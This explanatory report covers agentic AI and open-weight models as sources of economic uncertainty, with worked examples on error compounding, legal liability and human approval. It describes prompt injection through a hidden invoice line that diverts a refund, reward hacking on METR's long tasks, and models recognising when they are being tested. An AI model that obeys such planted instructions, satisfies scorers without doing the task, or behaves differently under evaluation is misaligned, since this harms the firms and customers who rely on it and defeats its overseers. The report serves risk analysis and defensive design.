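# Agentic AI and open-weight models as sources of economic and governance uncertainty

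## Agents, open weights and the meaning of uncertainty

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. In 2025, agents became common commercial products, and open-weight models came close in capability to the best models whose weights companies kept private. Both developments give people less control over what AI does. A firm that uses an agent no longer carries out every step of the work itself and may not see every step. A developer that publishes weights cannot withdraw the model afterwards or monitor how people use it. Firms, investors and governments have to plan around both developments, often without a reliable way to estimate the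 probabilities of different outcomes. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

### A model and its weights

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a network of simple processing units in layers, in which every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, the network produces an output for each example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The first stage of training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller sets of data, then changes the model's behaviour,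 including which requests it refuses. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a file of numbers that costs very little to copy.

The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers or those of a licensed host. Users send requests over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Since every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can log it, filter it, suspend the account behind it, or replace the model for all users at once. Users also depend on the provider's prices and terms.

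Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computers, even without a network connection. OpenAI published two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run them inside classified facilities without having a relationship with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. A hospital can run a model on its own premises and keep patient records there. Users can also fine-tune their copy, for example to improve its command of a minority language or to remove its refusals.

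However, the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Many users therefore reach open-weight models through a hosted service, as they would a closed model. OpenAI, for example, offered its two open-weight models on Microsoft's cloud at the same time as it released them for download. For users of a hosted service, the daily experience may be no different from that of a closed model, but if the host changes its terms, they can take the same weights elsewhere.

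### From drafting the letter to paying the refund

An AI assistant answers a request and leaves any action to the user. Suppose a customer complains that a supplier has charged twice for one delivery. If the supplier's clerk asks an assistant for a reply, it drafts a letter of apology, and the clerk can catch any mistake before the letter goes out or any money moves. An agent given the same complaint checks the accounts, matches both charges to the single delivery, sends the letter and issues the refund, and the clerk may first learn of the refund from the bank statement.

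A chatbot and an agent can use the same model, but the agent also has software that connects the model to tools. *Sapien* (2026) divides these tools into functions that gather information, such as reading an email, and functions that cause effects, such as executing a bank transfer. Reading the ledger belongs to the first group and paying the refund to the second. Tools also let an agent do damage directly, whereas a chatbot usually does damage when a person acts on its output. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, draws this contrast.

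There is no settled definition of an agent, and the definition used affects which systems are counted. Staufer and colleagues require four properties: operation with little human oversight, pursuit of complex goals, direct interaction with the world through tools, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. In practice, they require at least three tool calls without step-by-step direction. *ASTELD* (2026) adds memory that persists between interactions and excludes traditional automation, so a script that refunds every duplicate charge by a fixed rule would not qualify. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a much looser test that counts any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent.

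It is probably better to describe agents on several scales than on one. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates an agent's action space, which is what its tools let it reach, from its autonomy, which depends on how someone configures it. The supplier could connect the invoice agent to the payment system and still require the clerk to approve each refund, or it could let the agent pay small sums without approval.

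Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents from late 2025 and early 2026. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, a category that includes sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to reverse. The figures come from one provider, whose own model, Claude, classified the calls. The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions, and a low share is weak evidence of how much harm the worst of them might do.

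### Open-weight and open source

People often call downloadable models "open source", a software term meaning that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. Most AI releases are less open than the term implies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, without which nobody can reproduce the model from scratch. Anyone with the weights can still run and alter the model, but some changes require materials the developer never released. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the examples of changing the mixture of training data and trying a different architecture. The developer also has no obligation to publish the next version on the same terms.

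Openness is a matter of degree, and Bengio and colleagues divide it into seven levels. At the first level, no outsider can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through a particular application. The third lets other programs call the model through an API, and the fourth also lets customers fine-tune it through the API. The fifth level covers open-weight models, which outsiders can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. The sixth adds training data and code under a licence that restricts use, and the seventh removes the restrictions.

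A developer can reverse any of the first four levels of openness by closing an account or shutting down a server. From the fifth level onward, it cannot undo the release because other people have copies of the weights. Websites that host models can take one down, which deters casual users, but anyone with a stored copy can post it again. Licences do not restore much control either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

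### Knight's distinction

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk" from "uncertainty", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which one knows the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which one does not know the distribution, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group.

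Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* distinguishes hazards that can be measured from those that cannot. The chance that a perfect die shows a given face is one in six, which can be calculated without throwing it. The chance that a building burns down cannot be calculated this way, but an insurer with records of many buildings can estimate the proportion that will. A champagne maker loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and adds the loss to the price. Businesses can treat measurable hazards like these as costs, and Knight wrote that such a hazard "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". In his theory, only uncertainty that cannot be measured explains why some businesses earn a profit beyond the ordinary return on land, labour and capital.

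Suppose the supplier's agent issues 10,000 refunds a year averaging $200, pays 1% of them in error, and the firm recovers none of that money. The expected loss is $20,000, which the firm can budget for as the champagne maker does for burst bottles. If the firm knows only that the error rate is between 0.1% and 5%, the expected loss is between $2,000 and $100,000, and the firm has no basis for choosing one figure in that range to budget for.

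Later economists made this precise by replacing a single probability distribution with a set of them. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) describes one version, in which the set contains every distribution Q that satisfies D(Q‖P) ≤ η. Here P is a reference distribution, D is the relative entropy, which measures how far Q departs from P, and η is a limit that the analyst sets. When η is zero, the set contains only P, and the problem is one of risk. As η grows, the set includes more distributions, and the problem moves along a scale from Knight's risk toward his uncertainty.

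Even a wide set of probability distributions requires a list of possible events. *Dark Speculation* (2025) casts doubt on whether anyone can write such a list for frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. It borrows the term "radical uncertainty" from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King for situations in which nobody has thought of some of the relevant events.

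This uncertainty may be temporary, since agents could become insurable once they have a long enough record, but the record has to cover instances that stay alike. Knight's account gives the idea some support, because he allowed that even true uncertainties become a little more regular in groups. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, however, 24 of its 30 agents first appeared or received major new agentic features in 2024 and 2025. A record of errors from before such a change partly describes a different system. A downloaded model stays the same until its holder changes it, so a firm can build up a record on one fixed version, an advantage that discussions of the dangers of such models tend to overlook.

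### Capabilities, uses and rules

Three things are especially hard to assign probabilities to, and one is what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be afterwards. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They attached no probabilities to these paths, and a plan that suits one may be useless under another.

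It is also uncertain who uses a system and for what. Even the provider of a closed model sees only part of this. Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, or tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. Once weights are public, the developer cannot monitor deployments or trace misuse to its source, as Tse and colleagues write, and download counts do not show what people use the model for.

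The rules for AI agents are also unsettled. The European Union's AI Act is among the most comprehensive AI laws, yet *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act and its accompanying code of practice contain few specific requirements for model developers on overseeing agents, and that the code does not discuss model-level emergency stops. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Singapore's digital ministry announced a governance framework for agents on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A revised version followed on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), so companies that designed their controls around the January text had four months before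 the guidance changed.

### From 2022 to late 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT, an assistant in the sense used here, in November 2022. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, later did the same with its Kimi models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first release with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Interest in agents also rose steeply in 2025. More than twice as many research papers mentioned them that year as in the previous five years combined, and in a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Early in 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run themselves, raised both enthusiasm and alarm to a new height. By October 2026 other general-purpose personal agents were available,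 both as commercial products, such as Muse and Gemini Spark, and as open-source software, such as Hermes. Z.AI and Concordia AI also published their framework for managing the risks of frontier open-weight models in 2026.

### Reach and permanence

For most of this period, agents and open-weight models developed separately. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2025 relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which their developers run as closed services. But agents can also run on open-weight models, and then the agent's actions and the model's release can both be hard to reverse. Suppose that certain wording in a complaint reliably causes the invoice agent to pay refunds it should not. If the agent runs on a closed model, the provider can correct the fault for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version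 but cannot make anyone install it, and the faulty copies keep working. An assistant with the same fault would write bad letters that a clerk could throw away, whereas the agent sends money to outside accounts, and final payments are hard to recover.

Such an agent still faces some restraints. The supplier decides which accounts it can open, and the bank can refuse a transfer regardless of which model requested it. Tse and colleagues take the misuse of open weights seriously, but they leave loss of control over AI systems out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Restraints on an agent work best when the deployer, the person or organisation using the agent, wants them to work. A deployer who means harm also sets the agent's permissions, and with a downloaded model there is no provider who can object.

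## How an agent works and how its errors accumulate

A scaffold is the software that connects an agent's model to its tools. It sends text to the model, carries out the actions the model requests, and then calls the model again. Repeating this process lets an agent finish work that no single answer could complete. However, the agent can make a mistake at each step, and the next step may build on that mistake.

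### Around the loop

The supplier's invoice agent starts with a goal, which here is to handle a complaint about a double charge. The scaffold gives the model the complaint, the firm's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model then writes a plan: find the account, compare both charges with the delivery records, refund one and write to the customer. Nothing forces the agent to follow this plan, which affects later steps only because it stays in the text the model reads.

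To act, the model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format, such as an instruction to list all charges on one account. The scaffold checks that the agent is allowed to use the tool, runs it and adds the result to the text. The model receives only what the tool returns, not the ledger itself. If the search brought up another customer with a similar name, the agent then checks the wrong deliveries and refunds the wrong charge, even though each later step may be correct in itself.

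A model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the accumulated text each time, and this text serves as the model's working memory. Models accept only a limited amount of text. On a long task, the scaffold therefore has to cut or summarise the older parts, and it can lose a condition such as "no refunds on this account until the audit ends". Many agents also save notes for later tasks, and a wrong note can mislead the agent in cases unrelated to the original complaint.

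After each result, the model makes another call, changes the plan or reports that the task is finished. The run usually ends with that report, which can also be wrong. If the payment system accepts the refund but times out before confirming it, an agent that treats the timeout as a failure may pay a second time. Scaffolds therefore also limit running time or the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. These limits cap the cost of a run that keeps repeating steps, but they may not prevent a harmful payment, since it may need only one call.

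In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) divides a financial agent into four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. Placing control next to execution makes sense because an error in an earlier layer is only text until the agent acts on it. Gong expects most financial institutions to keep agents within narrow bounds in the near term, using them as supervised co-pilots, monitoring systems and restricted execution modules.

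### What tools, permissions and running time add

An agent with a payment tool can lose money directly, but tools that only read are also risky because outsiders write much of what an agent reads. In a technique called prompt injection, a fraudster can tell the agent to send a refund to a new account by hiding a line in an invoice. The model receives the firm's instructions and the fraudster's in one text and does not always distinguish between them.

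An agent's permissions determine how much a single action can affect. The supplier could let the agent refund only the account named in the complaint, up to $500, or give it the same payment tool with access to every customer's account. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use the term "blast radius" for the records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. They argue that a firm should include permissions the agent holds but does not normally use when it measures the blast radius, because an attacker may activate them. Bank regulators make a similar adjustment for credit lines that borrowers have not yet drawn on.

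The longer an agent runs, the more steps it takes. An agent that works through the night can resolve more complaints than one that stops after each complaint, but it can also repeat the same mistake on hundreds of accounts before anyone checks, unless a person has to approve each payment.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The deployer sets an agent's tools, permissions and limits, but how much the agent can do with them depends on its model. The best-known measure of this is the "time horizon", which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

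To set the human baseline, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what happens on the machine side. The agent gets tools and a loop, attempts each task six times within limits on tokens and time, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write out, p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

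log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

α reflects the agent's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

By this measure, GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The best models had reached roughly 40 hours by November, when METR published results on a suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI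 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is plausible. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks in the earlier suite had no usable human times, so METR relied on expert values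 instead. Long tasks were also scarce, making up only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, if long means eight hours or more. Cotra gives a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that suite.

On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs the automatic scorer had passed were illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The usual cause is reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

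The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

A two-hour "time horizon" refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person used for comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to an employee who knows the project, so the task times are longer than they would be for an insider.

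METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, whereas much paid work has neither. The November update included some work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task.

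OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents did work inside the company. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

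*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolation of METR's trend gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's own internal estimate of about 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure was extrapolated from another index rather than measured by METR, and some of the tasks that employees assigned may have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Even so, the gap is too large for a firm to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job it can safely delegate.

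The 50% rule is of limited help in assessing harm, because no supplier would keep an agent that mishandled half its refunds. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Deployers therefore need a different kind of estimate for the rare failures that matter most to them.

### The chance of harm over many steps

Nagaraj and Lee adapt one from banking. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the money it would lose, times the amount outstanding. They propose that the expected harm from an agent is roughly

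probability of a harmful action × severity × exposure

where exposure is the blast radius. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody recovers, and recovery requires someone both to detect the harm in time and to undo it.

Suppose the invoice agent has a 4.7% chance of making a wrong $200 refund in a session. The firm notices in time in 80% of cases and gets the money back in 75% of those, so it recovers 60% on average. The severity is therefore $80, and the expected loss is $3.76 per session. If the agent can apply the same mistaken refund to 500 accounts at once, the expected loss rises to $1,880, although the agent is no more likely to err. If the money goes to an outside account as a final payment, the firm recovers nothing, even if it notices the mistake quickly.

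The 4.7% comes from the second part of their account. Let h be the chance that one step causes harm and T the number of steps. The chance that a step goes without harm is 1 − h, the chance that all of them do is (1 − h)^T, and the chance of at least one harmful action is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.004, or one harmful step in 250 on average, the results are as follows.

| Steps | Chance of at least one harmful action | Average number of harmful actions |
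|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.7% | 0.05 |
| 24 | 9.2% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 250 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 4 |

An error rate that looks negligible for one step becomes serious over a few hundred. But the probability of at least one error rises more slowly as the number of steps grows. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps raises this probability "super-linearly at small h", which does not follow from their formula. If the probability over T steps is p, the probability over 2T steps is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p², which is never more than double p.

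The last column of the table, the average number of harmful actions (hT), may matter more for a firm's losses. The probability cannot go above 100%, but hT keeps rising in proportion to the number of steps, because an agent that has already paid one wrong refund can pay another.

### If the steps are not independent

The agent's loop is a good reason to doubt the formula's assumption that steps are independent and equally likely to cause harm. An agent that has picked the wrong customer's account is more likely to err at the next step because it is working from the wrong record. If h is 0.004 for the first 12 steps and 0.012 for the next 12, the chance of harm rises from 4.7% after 12 steps to 17.5% after 24, almost four times as much. Risk can therefore grow faster than the number of steps, but only if h rises.

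Agents can also catch their own mistakes, for example by comparing the name on the account with the name on the complaint before paying. If such checks stop half of all harmful actions, h falls to 0.002 and the chance of harm over 100 steps falls from 33% to 18%. If they stop nine in ten, the chance falls to about 4%. The agent has to check an irreversible action before taking it. The check also has to use information that doesn't depend on the original error, since rereading the wrong account will only confirm the mistake.

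Task results suggest that agents' failures cluster in particular kinds of task and do not fall evenly across steps. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's internal figures show that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks. If every minute of work carried the same independent chance of failure, an agent that completes 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete only about 11% of two-hour tasks and 1% of four-hour tasks. A failed task may cause no harm, for example if the agent gives up.

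When harmful actions cluster in certain sessions, using the average h in the formula overstates the chance of harm. Suppose h is 0.18 in 3% of sessions and 0.004 in the rest, for an average of about 0.0093. With that average, the formula gives a 10.6% chance of harm over 12 steps. The true figure across all sessions is 7.3%, because the harmful actions are concentrated in a few sessions that have several each. A firm that used the average would expect harm too often and be unprepared for how bad it is when it occurs.

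### One agent under attack

Those two values of h come from a simulation in which Nagaraj and Lee test their product of three factors. It covers 500,000 sessions, in each of which a customer-service agent with no special controls takes 12 consequential steps. In 3% of sessions there is an attack, which changes all three factors together. The chance of a financially harmful action at each step rises from 0.004 to 0.18, the share of harm that the firm can recover drops from 85% to 25%, and the exposure grows by a factor of 2.5. An attack also increases the likelihood of a small class of actions, irreversible outside transfers with a median size of $80,000.

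The average loss in the simulation is $1,775 per session, more than twice the $838 obtained by averaging each factor separately and multiplying the averages. Multiplying averages works only when the factors vary independently, and an attacker has a strong incentive to raise them together. For example, suppose two factors each equal 1 on nine days out of ten and 10 on the tenth. Each averages 1.9, and the product of the averages is about 3.6. But if both reach 10 on the same day, the average of their product is 10.9.

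The gap is wider for the worst sessions. One session in a hundred loses more than $16,764, and one in a thousand loses more than $373,084, which is 210 times the average loss. Attacked sessions make up 98% of the worst 1%. Sessions in that 1% lose about $166,000 on average and account for roughly 94% of all the money lost. A pilot of a few dozen sessions would probably miss these losses, but a firm that runs many sessions would see them regularly. Even when humans review the agent's riskiest actions, the simulation still produces about 6.6 irreversible catastrophes per 10,000 sessions, or about 660 a year for a firm that handles a million sessions annually.

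Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters for illustration, so none of these amounts is an estimate for a real agent. They ask readers to treat the results as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts". Attacks dominate largely because Nagaraj and Lee assume that an attack makes each step 45 times as dangerous. An agent that reads only the firm's own records would face fewer attacks than one that opens mail from strangers, and an attack would raise h less for a model that better resists hidden instructions. The general result depends less on the chosen parameters, since it requires only that the factors get worse together.

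Real values of h are hard to obtain. If an agent takes 750 steps without causing harm, a firm can conclude with 95% confidence only that h is below about 0.004, and only if future steps resemble those 750. With ordinary mistakes, the future may resemble the past, and the firm can build up a record much as an insurer does. But attackers look for methods that are not in the record, so Nagaraj and Lee class the uncertainty about attackers as Knightian.

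## Supervising agents and assigning responsibility

Suppose a fraudster sends the supplier an invoice that contains a hidden instruction, and the invoice agent follows it. The agent replaces a customer's bank details with the fraudster's and then pays the customer's $40,000 refund into the new account. Without the refund, the customer misses a payment of its own and incurs a $5,000 penalty. Apart from the fraudster, the case involves five parties, none of whom sees the whole sequence as it happens: the model's developer, the maker of the agent software, the supplier that deployed the agent, the clerk who gave it the task, and the customer.

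### What each party could see and prevent

| Party | What it could see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text passing through its service, but not where the money went | Train the model to resist hidden instructions; suspend an account |
| Maker of the agent software | Its own design, and live activity only if it hosts the software | Make approval the default for changes to bank details |
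| Supplier (deployer) | The ledger, the agent's permissions and logs, the bank statement | Limit sums and payees; require approval |
| Clerk (user) | The complaint and the agent's report | Check the payee, if the software shows it before payment |
| Customer | That the refund has not arrived | Raise the alarm afterwards |

The supplier had the most control over this payment. A rule against refunds to any account added in the past week would have stopped it, whatever the model did. But the supplier cannot tell why the model followed the instructions in the invoice, and it may see the trick only once. The developer of a closed model serves many firms and could notice the same trick in several of them. If the firms instead run downloaded weights on their own machines, nobody can see what happens across all of them.

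### How the law would treat the payment

Agency law makes a principal answerable for what its agent does with the authority it has given, but the agent has to be a person or an organisation. US law generally treats a program as a tool, so a court would probably regard the refund as the supplier's own act. Blaming the software is unlikely to work. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned an assistant rather than an agent. Its reasoning seems to apply at least as well to an agent, since the deployer has given it more power.

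A software company can be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to its screening software. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

Under contract law, paying a stranger does not normally discharge a debt, so the supplier still owes the customer $40,000. Whether the supplier must also cover the $5,000 penalty depends on the contract and on whether such a loss was foreseeable. The supplier could try to recover its money from the software maker or the developer, but standard terms for business software usually cap or exclude such claims.

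Responsibility is harder to assign when programs make contracts with each other. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's platform. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this breached its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what its programmer had known and believed. That test works for software that follows fixed rules, but an agent built on a language model chooses its own steps, so perhaps nobody had any belief about the particular deal it made.

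The customer has no contract with the developer or the software maker, so it would have to sue them for negligence. It would need to show that they owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the loss. Models' vulnerability to hidden instructions is well known, which helps the customer, but there is no settled standard for how well a model must resist them. Common-law courts also often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which is a larger obstacle. The customer would have a much stronger case if the agent's mistake had injured someone or wrecked a machine.

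Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. US courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company could not use it to recover a missing refund.

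The supplier would therefore probably bear most of the loss. That gives it a good reason to limit what the agent can pay, which it can do cheaply. The developer has much less reason to fix the weakness in the model, unless customers leave or courts start to set aside the liability caps.

### Approval before action

The scaffold can hold a proposed action until a person approves it. A clerk who saw only the agent's summary, "refund to existing customer", would probably have approved the refund, but might have phoned the customer after seeing that the money was going to an account added that morning.

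Approval also takes time. Suppose a company runs 500 agents, each of which takes 200 consequential actions a day, or 100,000 in all. If people review 2% of these actions at three minutes each, the reviews take 100 hours a day, which would occupy about 13 people working eight-hour days. The other 98,000 actions go ahead without review. Reviewing every action would take 625 people.

Which actions a company reviews matters as much as how many. If one action in 250 is harmful, as in the earlier illustration, there are 400 harmful actions a day, and a random 2% sample contains about eight of them. If the company instead selects its 2,000 reviews using rules that pick out 60% of the harmful actions, the reviews include 240 of them. Reviewers who spot four in five of these stop 192, and the other 208 harmful actions go through.

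Financial regulators have moved toward selection of this kind. On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation. The FSB's guidance is not binding, but the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the draft's 12 practices to influence how supervisors treat banks. The draft warned that people may find it "difficult or impossible" to override or remedy an agent's actions, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the draft's advice on oversight.

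The final guidance of 15 October calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For the supplier, the triggers might be any change of bank details and any refund above $5,000. The scaffold should apply them, because a hidden instruction that misleads the model could also cause it to skip approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warns in the final text that agents "do not reason like humans". This seems right, because the risk of dismissal and prosecution may deter an employee from diverting a refund but does not deter software.

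Singapore's framework for agents is also voluntary but covers organisations in every sector. Like the FSB's guidance, it recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions. It also recommends that organisations decide beforehand which tasks suit an agent and limit the tools and data it can reach. The people who use agents bear some responsibility too. Limits on access work even without a reviewer, since an agent that cannot change bank details cannot divert a refund in this way. The FSB's guidance may have more practical force because bank supervisors can ask about it when they examine a firm.

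Under either framework, approval may still become a formality. In the random sample, a reviewer approves 249 harmless actions for every harmful one, and after that many approvals may not read the next request. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of its coding agent let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Even if its reviewers are inattentive, a company has a record that a person approved each payment, and the clerk may take the blame for errors that nobody could have caught at that pace.

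Better triggers partly solve the problem. If 240 of the 2,000 queued actions are harmful, about one request in eight should be refused, which gives the reviewer a reason to stay alert. A company can also plant fake harmful requests and count how many its reviewers catch, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. Anthropic's figures can also be interpreted more favorably, because experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Instead of approving actions in advance, they may have been watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That may be enough for software work, but it would not protect a payment that cannot be reversed.

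### Agents that check other agents

A company short of reviewers might have its agents check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It could not do both, because catching 95% in the test data meant treating at least 27 of 100 patients at $4,000 each. The others cost $500 each, so the average was at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up for savings. In the basic team, a manager divided the job among eight coders. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

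Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But for a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

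A group chat did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's modules, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also failed. The most reliable remedy was both to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program.

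The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to attempt a fix when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. On the news recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A further test used consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. In that test, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the score of teams running on Opus 4.1 above that of a single agent.

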